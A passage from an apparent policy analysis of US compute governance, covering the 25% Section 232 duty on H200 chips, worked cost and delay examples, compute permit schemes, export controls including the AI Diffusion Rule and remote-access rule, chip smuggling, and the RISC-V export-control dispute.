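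The administration had already come close to this problem in 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling weaker chips to China. For the H200, Trump first asked for 50%, Nvidia's Jensen Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. Huang described the bargaining to members of Congress in December 2026, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

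The January rules collect that share as an import duty. An export licence requires, among other things, a test by an independent laboratory in the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for the test. None of the seven exemptions covers chips that will be re-exported, so the importer pays 25%. Drawback isn't available, so the government keeps the money when the chips go on to China. The proclamation doesn't mention this arrangement, but White & Case infer it from the technical bands and the list of exempt uses. Cassidy Levy Kent say this is a novel use of Section 232, if that is the purpose.

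The duty is odd because Congress wrote the section to deal with imports that endanger the country, yet here the government requires the import and then taxes it. The government can answer that the duty is due on arrival, whether or not the chip later leaves. A challenger could reply that the exemptions cover most of the chips that stay, while the bar on drawback (the refund of duty on goods that are later exported) keeps the tax on those that leave. That argument seems plausible, but the company best placed to make it in court is Nvidia, which negotiated the rate and so may not want to challenge it.

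The duty has raised modest sums by the industry's standards. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If all of those chips were dutiable at their sale price, the duty came to about $600 million. Chinese authorities also held up the chips, and the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August 2026, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and the US Treasury keeps any duty already paid on them even if Beijing refuses.

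### The emergency-powers ruling and the wider tariff

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down a different group of tariffs, which Trump had imposed on most countries under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The ruling did not affect Section 232, which deals with imports more directly. The Court had already settled the main question about Section 232 in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), when it held that the power to adjust imports allowed the President to charge licence fees on foreign oil. The 2026 ruling also made little difference to the price of a taxed H200 server, because the January proclamation had exempted such goods from most of the emergency tariffs.

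Presidents can still use the section as a first step towards a tariff. In October 2026 Trump declared imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security but ordered negotiations before any duty, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). The chip proclamation has a similar second phase, in which "significant" tariffs on semiconductors in general are expected once trade talks end, with relief for companies that invest in American production.

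A Commerce Department report on data-centre chips, due on 1 July 2026, was to be the first test of the exemptions. Commerce had still not published it in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan also cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that applying the 25% rate to data centres would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The group represents companies that would pay the tariff, so its estimate is probably high.

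*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the duty applied to almost none of the roughly $143.2 billion of computer processing units imported in the first half of 2026. Hsiao attributes this to the data-centre exemption, but the ceilings on the duty's bands must also account for much of it, since Nvidia's newer chips are above them. Ending the exemption would therefore raise little money unless the government also widened the bands.

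In August officials were considering much wider duties, phased in over time, that could cover laptops, data-centre servers and gaming hardware, according to an account of a Politico report reproduced in Slashdot's *US Considers Fresh Round of Tariffs On Semiconductors* (2026). That would extend the tariff from two AI chips to ordinary personal computers. Industry representatives objected that American factories couldn't meet the demand and that the proposed duty-free allowances would not even cover the largest cloud companies. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

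Taiwan's economy ministry said on 26 November that Washington had not yet put forward the wider tariff, and that an agreement signed early in the year already gave Taiwan preferential terms for it, as udn's *美232半導體關稅* (2026) reports.

Meanwhile the administration was rebuilding the tariffs that the Court had struck down. It used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which *Tariff-ied!* (National Law Review, 2026) explains permits duties in response to unfair foreign practices. The proposals of 25 November cover 14 economies. They exempt servers, PCs and chips, except that importers would pay up to 10% more on those from China, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. Games consoles, which are locked-down computers, are not on the exempt list, so importers could pay a duty on them that they would not pay on open computers. Public comments close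 on 5 January 2027, and the deadline for a final decision is 11 March.

### What the duty adds to one server

The price of the Texas server depends on the configuration and the contract, so this example uses round numbers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) values an H100 at $30,000. The example assumes the same price for each H200, which is probably a little low, and $60,000 for the rest of the server. Shipping and insurance add another $3,000, but US customs excludes them when it values the goods.

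| | Exempt laboratory | Buyer with no exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Rest of the server | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Duty | $0 | $75,000 |
| Shipping and insurance | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Landed cost | $303,000 | $378,000 |

The duty is 25% of $300,000, or $75,000, because it applies to the whole article that contains the chips. A buyer who imports only the boards with the H200s, and gets the other parts separately, pays 25% of $240,000, or $60,000. A buyer who chooses a server with B200s pays no duty and gets a faster machine, though at a higher price. The tariff therefore gives anybody who can afford the newer chip a reason to buy more computing power.

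The importer hands over the money but may not bear the cost. In a competitive market, the split depends on how strongly each side reacts to price:

buyers' share = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

If a 1% higher price leads manufacturers to supply 3% more and customers to buy 1% less, buyers bear three-quarters of a small tax. A chipmaker that can sell the same server in another country has little reason to cut its price for a taxed American customer, especially during a shortage of memory chips, so that customer would probably bear nearly all of the tax. The economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found in 2019 that American importers and consumers had borne almost the full cost of the 2018 tariffs.

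Nvidia had more reason to absorb part of the duty on sales to China, because it had no untaxed legal route for the H200 and its customers there could turn to Chinese chips. Huang's effort to bring the rate down from 50% is consistent with Nvidia absorbing some of the duty, but a seller who passes on the whole tax would also prefer a lower rate, because higher prices drive away some customers.

### How long a duty sets buyers back

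Computing gets cheaper over time, so a buyer with a fixed budget can wait until falling prices cancel out the duty. Suppose the price of each operation falls by 30% a year. After t years it is 0.7^t times today's price, and a buyer who pays 25% more is back to today's untaxed price when:

1.25 × 0.7^t = 1

t = ln 1.25 ÷ ln(1/0.7) = 0.223 ÷ 0.357 = 0.63 years

That is a delay of about seven and a half months. As long as the duty and the rate of decline stay the same, the taxed buyer remains that far behind an untaxed one with the same budget, rather than falling further behind each year.

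The result is sensitive to the assumed fall in prices, and the delay grows slowly as the duty rises.

| Duty | Delay if prices fall 30% a year | Delay if prices fall 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 1.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 500% | 5.0 years | 11.0 years |

If prices stop falling, as they can in a shortage, waiting doesn't help, and the buyer gets a fifth less computing for the same money. A rich buyer can avoid the delay by spending 25% more. So a tariff at ordinary rates does little to stop a well-funded company from training a dangerous model. It mainly holds back buyers who were already short of money. A duty high enough to delay everyone by five years would multiply the price of a server by six.

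### Renting from abroad

A buyer can also leave the server outside the country. If a cloud company installs it in Canada, an American firm can send it programs and data over the internet and receive the results without importing the server. The provider may charge extra for distance and profit. As long as those charges total less than $75,000 over the life of the server in the example, renting is cheaper than importing.

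A tariff on data-centre equipment can therefore move computing power abroad without reducing it. The trade group estimates that ending the data-centre exemption would lead companies to cancel, delay or build elsewhere roughly $450 billion of planned capacity. A government that mainly wants revenue or domestic factories may accept some of this loss. But if it wants to supervise AI development, it would no longer be able to monitor the machines that moved, while its own companies kept using them.

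To close the gap, the law has to apply to the use of a computer wherever the computer is. Export officials took a step towards this in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes their rule on foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. A tax could do the same by charging domestic customers for the computing they buy abroad, much as some countries charge sales tax on foreign streaming services. The tax office would then need records of cloud use, which contain more private information than customs forms do.

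A tariff is also limited to imports, so customs can't charge one on a processor made in Arizona and sold in Texas. To tax that processor, Congress would have to pass an excise, which is a tax on the sale of a product wherever it was made.

### Taxes and tradable permits

Tariffs and excises set a price and let buyers decide how much to use. With tradable permits, the government instead decides the total, hands out or auctions permits that add up to it, and lets companies buy and sell them. Several governments limit carbon emissions this way. If officials misjudge demand, a tax results in the wrong quantity, while permits result in an unexpected price. Permits are therefore the better fit when the danger depends on the total amount of computing, and a tax is better when the main worry is the cost to users.

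Bornstein and Bedi propose permits for running finished AI models. Their aims are to cut emissions and to give universities and small companies something to sell, and they leave training out because they think a cap on it would damage research. In their model, a company chooses how many operations, x, to run in a year. More operations reduce its models' errors, which the model represents as 1/x^k, where k describes how quickly the errors shrink. Each operation costs a. The company wants the lowest sum of errors and costs, and without any regulation it chooses:

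x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With permits that trade at a price b for each operation, it chooses:

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The permit price has the same effect on this choice as a tax of b. Even a company with spare permits has a reason to economise, since every operation it runs uses up a permit it could have sold. The number of free permits affects the company's profit but not x.

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, in arbitrary units, the unregulated company runs 10 operations. A tax or permit price of 0.0025, a quarter of the operating cost, cuts that by about 11%, to 8.94. Under the tax, the company pays the government for all 8.94. If it has free permits for 10, it pays nothing and can sell the 1.06 it doesn't use. The same tax would cut use by 18% if k were 0.1 but by only 5% if k were 3, so a government that doesn't know k can't predict how much its tax will reduce use.

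Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies provably use fewer operations under their system. The proof assumes that permits have a positive price, which requires them to be scarce. If every company were like the one above and held permits for 10, all of them would want to sell and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero and use would return to 10. To reduce use to 8.94, the government would have to issue each company permits for only 8.94, and then no company would have any left over to sell.

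The way Bornstein and Bedi allocate permits makes scarcity harder to achieve. Each company's allowance is its output, measured in operations, multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per operation and by an adjustment factor. A company that matches the benchmark and has a factor of 1 gets enough permits for all its operations, and if its output doubles, so does its allowance. This rewards efficient chips and software but doesn't cap the total number of permits. Bornstein and Bedi expect a tightening benchmark to reduce the number of operations, but its direct effect is to reduce the electricity each one takes.

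The older method, grandfathering, gives each company a shrinking fraction of its past use. That does limit the total, but it favours the companies that used the most before the scheme began, and a new company would have to buy every permit it needs. Bornstein and Bedi prefer the benchmark partly because free permits that grow with output give companies less reason to move abroad. They call such moves "AI leakage". As with a tariff, a limit strict enough to reduce computing at home also makes foreign computing more attractive.

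Permits for computing operations also require someone to count the operations each company runs throughout the year, including on rented machines, and to verify the count. Permits for the chips themselves instead require a record of who owns each chip. A proposal called Plan A would extend chip permits to consumer chips.

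## How export controls on processors work

Officials can block a sale by refusing an export licence, whereas an importer can always pay a tariff and take the goods. Officials also expect the seller to know who the customer is and how they will use the goods. Since the first controls on AI chips in October 2022, American officials have revised how far the controls reach several times, and have extended them to computing power rented over the internet as well as shipments of hardware.

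### One server, five buyers

Suppose an American seller has five orders for the eight-chip H200 server in the tariff example and has to work out which need a licence.

The seller first classifies the product on the Commerce Department's numbered list of controlled goods. Most GPUs fall under entry 3A090 or 3A991, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*. Entry 3A090 covers chips above the performance thresholds, and 3A991 covers weaker ones, with lighter restrictions. Computers that contain a 3A090 chip, including this server, fall under entry 4A090.

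Next the seller checks the destination. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which advanced GPUs generally need a licence, whoever the buyer is. The seller also needs a licence to supply any company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the server is going to Canada. The seller also checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can't receive controlled goods without a licence, and asks whether the use is military.

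Exporters can make some shipments under a licence exception instead of filing a full application. Since 2023 they have been able to send China certain gaming cards and weaker data-centre chips by notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security in advance. The H200 is too powerful to qualify. A regulation that revised the procedure, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), requires at least 25 days' notice. The exporter submits the chip's performance scores and a data sheet showing how the maker markets it.

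If no exception fits, the seller applies for a license online. The bureau estimates that the form takes 29.7 minutes, but collecting evidence from a customer in Shanghai can take weeks. Commerce consults other departments and then applies a review standard, which largely decides the result. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they start without a preference.

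| Buyer of the H200 server | Licence needed? | Review standard |
|---|---|---|
| University in Canada | No | None |
| American company's data centre in Malaysia | No, but the supplier reports monthly | None |
| Company in the United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless pre-approved | Presumption of approval |
| Private company in Shanghai | Yes | Case by case |
| The same company's data centre in Malaysia | Yes | Presumption of denial |

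In the last two rows, a Chinese company surprisingly has a better chance of getting the server in Shanghai than in Malaysia, because in January 2026 the government relaxed the standard only for exports from the United States to China and Macau.

A seller who violates export controls can owe a civil penalty even if the violation was unintentional. Greenberg Traurig put the maximum at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and deliberate offenders face up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* describes two settlements. Applied Materials sent $126 million of chipmaking machines through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List, and in February 2026 it agreed to pay $252 million, the most the statute allows. Bosch, which reported its own violations, agreed to pay half the value of its unlicensed sales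 to Huawei.

### Chips made abroad

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a shipment to Shanghai need not pass through the United States. American law still covers it under the foreign direct product rule. A chip comes under the rule if certain American technology or software was used directly to make it, or if it comes from a factory whose main equipment is itself a product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American software and machines. Until 2025 the rule covered only shipments to listed countries and to companies based in some of them, but the text in AGORA's archive extended it to any location worldwide.

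US export controls still apply to a chip after delivery. A Malaysian data centre that sells its old servers to a neighbour may need permission from the US government, and a foreign company that buys chips knowing they were exported illegally also breaks US law.

The US government has gone further in controlling the machines that make chips. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a December 2024 provision that could cover a machine made anywhere in the world if the machine contains a single American chip. Under the October 2022 rules, American toolmakers had to pull their service engineers out of China's advanced factories at once, while their foreign competitors only had to remove staff with US passports. American jurisdiction over foreign companies works best when those companies' governments cooperate, and Japan and the Netherlands cooperated only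 in part. They later restricted spare parts and upgrades but refused to restrict servicing, so Chinese factories kept much of their foreign support.

### Deemed exports

An engineer can also break export law without sending anything abroad. If a chip designer in California shows controlled design files to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, this counts as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The rule covers source code and technology, such as designs and manufacturing methods. It doesn't treat permanent residents or people with asylum as foreign. Published material and most basic university research are exempt, although encryption researchers had to go to court in the 1990s over what they could publish.

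Of all export controls, the rules on deemed exports come closest to regulating ordinary life inside the country, but they barely affect computer owners. A Chinese student who runs a program on an H100 at an American university learns nothing about how to build one, so the university hasn't exported any technology. The bureau also left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement when it introduced the AI-chip controls in 2022, although older controls on chip technology still covered them. The people most affected work in chip companies and laboratories.

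### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first AI-chip controls on 7 October 2022, mainly targeting China. In October 2023 it extended their licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through intermediaries elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the requirement worldwide with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

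The framework sorted countries into three tiers, which *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares to first class, coach and no ticket. Eighteen allies could buy processors almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries were in the middle tier, which put Switzerland, Israel and India alongside Yemen. That tier also included Poland and the Baltic states, which split the European Union's single market between tiers.

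Each country in the middle tier could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip used earlier, those chips would draw about 75 megawatts. Malaysia was on course to have about 3,500 megawatts of data centre capacity by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the most advanced Nvidia chips.

Companies could exceed the national cap if they met security conditions. A local company with government approval could install the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100 chips by the end of 2027. American companies could build in middle-tier countries if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States, at least three-quarters in the United States and its 18 allies combined, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

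The rule exempted small orders, so a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up the country's allowance. Hindustan Times' *White House unveils new AI chip sale limits amid industry opposition* reported that officials intended this exemption for universities and research institutes, and that they exempted gaming chips from the controls altogether. Even this rule, the widest export control the United States has written for processors, let a foreign university buy more computing power than almost any university owned.

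The caps fixed an amount of computing power, so a cap equivalent to 50,000 H100s would allow only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. CSIS argues that the caps would therefore shrink quickly, but they would have shrunk only relative to what American companies were building, and keeping the middle tier a generation behind was the stated aim. CSIS's political objection is stronger. Countries that had accepted American controls on China might not accept limits on themselves, and the framework gave them a reason to look for other suppliers. It also required licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models but not for published ones. This made open models, which came mainly from Chinese developers, more attractive.

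The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It cited the burden on industry and resentment among countries given "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, so nobody knows whether national caps would have worked.

### Selling the H200 to China

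In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026, 91 FR 1684) moved license applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,918, narrowly qualifies.

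The exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the American market. The total processing performance of a product shipped to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product since it went on sale. If American customers have received a million H200s, China and Macau can receive up to 500,000. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero because no American customers would have received it.

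An independent laboratory then tests a sample of chips from each shipment to confirm that their arithmetic speed, memory and connections are no better than the licence application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no stake in any party to the deal. The test is a good check on whether the seller has shipped the right chip, but it doesn't show who will use it.

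Officials depend mostly on what the buyer tells the exporter. The buyer has to describe how it screens its own customers and secures its building. If it rents out computing power, the exporter must also give the bureau a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer must keep military and blacklisted users off the chips, and it needs the bureau's approval to pass on models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. The bureau can check these statements by any method, but an inspection inside China needs Chinese cooperation.

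These conditions have had little testing because few H200s reached mainland China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that "very few" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers for up to 100,000 chips each, according to James, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. The Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors and issued its own import licences case by case. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, according to Financial Express. Nvidia stopped shipping to China that month without giving a reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). For most of 2026, then, Chinese import policy kept out more H200s than American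 licensing did.

### Smuggling

Nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, so every estimate is rough. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published the best-known one in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Working from press reports and other public evidence, it estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

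Even the median estimate is large. If all of those chips were H100s, they could do as much arithmetic as about 940,000 H20s, the chip Nvidia was then selling legally to China. They would also have exceeded everything OpenAI was using at the end of 2023. At the low end of the range, smuggling would have been only a minor problem. The Financial Times supported a higher figure in July 2025, reporting from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months. At $500,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 16,000 chips, or 64,000 a year at that rate.

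Smugglers mostly use old methods: buyers in third countries, shell companies and false descriptions of the goods. In Texas, Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors made the case public on 8 December, the day Trump announced that China could buy the H200. At $30,000 a chip, the case involved about 5,000 chips, or 4% of the median estimate of chips smuggled in a single year. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. If they prove it, one group may have diverted tens of thousands of chips, and the median estimate will look reasonable or even low.

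The bureau's largest recent penalties were against companies such as Applied Materials and Bosch, which have compliance departments and reputations to protect. None of those settlements involved smuggled AI chips. A large fine does much less to deter a trader who can close one company and open another, which is one reason some members of Congress want chips to report their own location.

### Renting instead of buying

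Chinese companies could also rent computing power, which looked legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of American AI chips while sales to China fell. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The bureau had long advised that a company providing computing power over the internet exports nothing, because no hardware, software or technology goes to the user.

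In November 2026 it changed course. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule had exempted as a small order. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours of H100 time, according to the model card (data sheet) Meta published with it, and would have taken 760 chips more than four and a half years. So the threshold rules out training on that scale but allows companies to train smaller models and run finished ones. Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing between buildings.

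The seller has to find out who its customer's customers are. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese users. The operator is responsible too. If it takes on a large Chinese customer after installing the chips, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer of the hardware, even though the chips haven't moved. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports it. This exemption should help some shopping and social-media companies.

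The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where most buyers need a licence, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the bureau's 2023 rule, exporters also need a licence to send chips "for an entity" based in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the bureau now maintains this phrase always included a Chinese company using more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. The bureau advises companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves.

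The bureau's legal authority to restrict remote access to chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. The bureau's support for the bill will make it somewhat harder to persuade a judge that it already had the power. Its best argument is that it still regulates the export of a physical chip based on the chip's intended use, as export law has always done. That argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips that a foreign operator installed years ago.

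The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in a year, but that Nvidia expected no effect because other customers were waiting for the chips. If Nvidia is right, the rule shifts computing power to other buyers without reducing the total. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures.

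On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website or app. Technology that is already public is exempt. Until Beijing issues a final list, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

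### Owners inside the United States

The November rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because export law applies to goods that leave the country or are transferred within foreign countries. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia doesn't need one under this rule to rent them in Virginia.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The reporting duty rested on an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked a year later, before the department had adopted a final rule. A cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for information, so an identity check for export purposes, unlike the controls on shipping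 chips, would affect every American who rents a server.

Somebody in Ohio who buys an H200 server needs no licence and doesn't have to tell the government what programs it runs. The obligations begin when the owner sends the server abroad. Even a gamer who sells a used RTX 5090 to a buyer in China becomes an exporter and needs permission. The January rule favours domestic buyers, since exporters have to fill US orders before Chinese ones.

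Export controls restrict the supply of processors abroad but not their ownership within the United States. This is partly deliberate, because the aim is to keep American computing ahead of China's, and partly because of what Congress authorised. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security power over exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. The bureau has used that power to tell companies in Malaysia which customers they may serve, but it could not limit how many processors a company in Texas may own unless Congress passed a different law.

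## Whether open chip designs can be restricted

Export controls cover information about chips as well as the chips themselves, but they mostly exempt publicly available information. Engineers now publish complete processor designs. If people could build fast computers from these designs without help, limits on the sale of Nvidia's chips would achieve little.

### Instruction sets, designs and reprogrammable chips

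An instruction set is the list of instructions a processor can carry out, and software for that processor can use only those. Intel and the British company Arm own the best-known instruction sets and charge other chip designers for using them. RISC-V, which Krste Asanović and his students began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, is free for anyone to use, and its smallest version has 40 instructions.

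RISC-V International, the body in charge of the standard, publishes the specification but no processor designs. A company can build a RISC-V chip and keep the design secret. Libnanews' *RISC-V* notes that two compatible chips can differ greatly in speed and price.

Other groups do publish designs. CVA6, for example, is a processor from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that uses the RISC-V instruction set and can run Linux. Its design is a set of text files in a language that describes circuits, and anyone can download and change them.

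The quickest way to turn such files into a working machine is to use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip full of small logic blocks whose connections the owner sets by loading a file. The owner can configure an FPGA as a CVA6 and reconfigure it as a different processor later the same day. This flexibility makes circuits larger and slower than on a fixed chip. Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose found in 2007 that ordinary logic took about 35 times as much area on an FPGA and ran three to four times slower.

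### The exclusion for published information

US export rules don't apply to most unclassified technology or software once somebody has made it public without restricting its further distribution. The regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, lists libraries, open conferences and public websites among the ways to do this. It also covers drafts that an author sends to reviewers or foreign co-authors, intending to publish them. An engineer in California can therefore post a processor design for Chinese readers to download, and showing the posted file to a Chinese colleague is not a deemed export. The exclusion covers only the information, so a chip made from a published design still needs an export licence if it is fast enough.

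The regulation makes exceptions for some encryption software and for firearm files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Firearm files are a concern because the machines that use them fit in a garage. Officials could write a similar exception for chip layouts, but it would achieve much less, because only chip factories can use the layouts and the government can regulate many of those factories directly.

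### The dispute over RISC-V

Members of Congress began pressing for controls on RISC-V in 2023. Senator Marco Rubio said China was using it to dodge American sanctions, according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. That November, members of the House Select Committee on China (2023) and other lawmakers argued in a letter that the Commerce Department could require Americans to get a licence before working with China on RISC-V or any other instruction set. They cited a report that China accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022.

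This would have restricted people's work but not the published document. In a 2023 Reuters article republished by Dawn, Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer and former Commerce Department official, said that governments seldom regulate open discussion of technology but that doing so isn't impossible. Jack Kang of SiFive, a Californian company that designs RISC-V processors, compared the idea to banning Americans from working on the internet.

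In April 2024 the Commerce Department replied that it was reviewing the risks but would have to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups, according to Nellis in *US is reviewing risks of China's use of RISC-V chip technology*. The department's 2019 controls on Huawei had caused similar harm. According to CSET, they drove American companies out of telecoms standards bodies until the department wrote an exemption to let them back in.

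RISC-V's governing body moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020, after foreign members raised concerns about possible American trade curbs, according to Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. RISC-V International says the move didn't circumvent any restrictions, because there were none on RISC-V, and that it calmed fears of political disruption. CSET concludes that the US government can no longer stop the body from publishing standards or admitting Chinese companies. The only clear option left is to restrict what Americans do within the organization.

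Senator Mark Warner proposed a narrower approach in September 2025. He asked officials to consider using their deemed-export powers when American companies contribute to projects in which blacklisted Chinese companies hold governance roles (Senator Warner's office, 2025). He wrote that Chinese companies, including blacklisted ones such as Huawei, held nearly half the seats on RISC-V's board. He also acknowledged that officials had historically read the export rules as not covering most open-source technology. Unless they changed that reading, the proposal would mainly affect unpublished work and private advice.

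Pressure continued in 2026, when a retired US colonel urged the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to bring RISC-V under export control, according to 鉅亨網's *中國AI晶片自主研發面臨新挑戰*. By early December the Commerce Department had not done so. American companies were still involved in the standard. Xataka's *China quiere usar RISC-V para escapar de Arm/x86* reports that MIPS, owned by the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries, was working on it with Chinese companies.

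Asanović, a creator of RISC-V, told Feng (2026) in *Amid U.S.–China chip rivalry, open-standard designers warn their vision is at risk* that controlling a free online standard makes no sense and that China would simply write its own. He is not a neutral source, but the Chinese company Loongson had already introduced its own instruction set in 2021. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Feng that RISC-V helps China innovate faster but doesn't provide a finished design.

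RISC-V probably matters less for AI than the letters suggest. CSET notes that AI chips typically use their designers' own instruction sets and that RISC-V mostly competes for CPUs. That may be changing: 鉅亨網 reports that engineers at a Chinese GPU company are moving almost all new designs to RISC-V because they fear losing their Arm licences. Even then, the instruction set is only part of a system. In September 2026, SiFive and AMD demonstrated an AI server with RISC-V processors, but AMD's graphics cards did the AI calculations.

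### From file to chip

A designer writes or downloads the circuit description and tests it in simulation or on an FPGA. Software then converts the description into logic gates, places them on the chip and draws the wires between them. The software needs a process design kit, which describes what a particular factory can make. A few factories have published kits for old processes, but advanced factories share theirs only under contract. A published design for a fast chip therefore usually needs more work before a factory could use it.

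The factory next needs masks, the patterned plates used to make each layer of the chip. It then spends weeks or months building up the layers on a silicon wafer. Another company may then cut up the wafer, package the chips and test them.

| Step | Individual | University | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write or adapt a design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run it on a purchased FPGA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draw a layout | For old processes | For modern ones, with licensed software | Yes |
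| Make the chip | About 100 transistors | Simple circuits | Only a few states, mostly with foreign machines |

In 2021, Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a 100-transistor chip in a garage. An RTX 5090 has about 92 billion transistors. No state makes the most advanced chips alone. Even the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines.

People without a factory can have chips made on a multi-project wafer, where many customers put their designs on the same set of masks and split the cost. In 2025, the service wafer.space offered a thousand small chips on a 180-nanometre process for $7,000. Process names in nanometres are now mostly labels, but a smaller number means smaller transistors and usually a faster chip. These services are fragile. Efabless, which had organised many of the cheapest runs, shut down in March 2025 with customers' chips unfinished.

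### What the results can do

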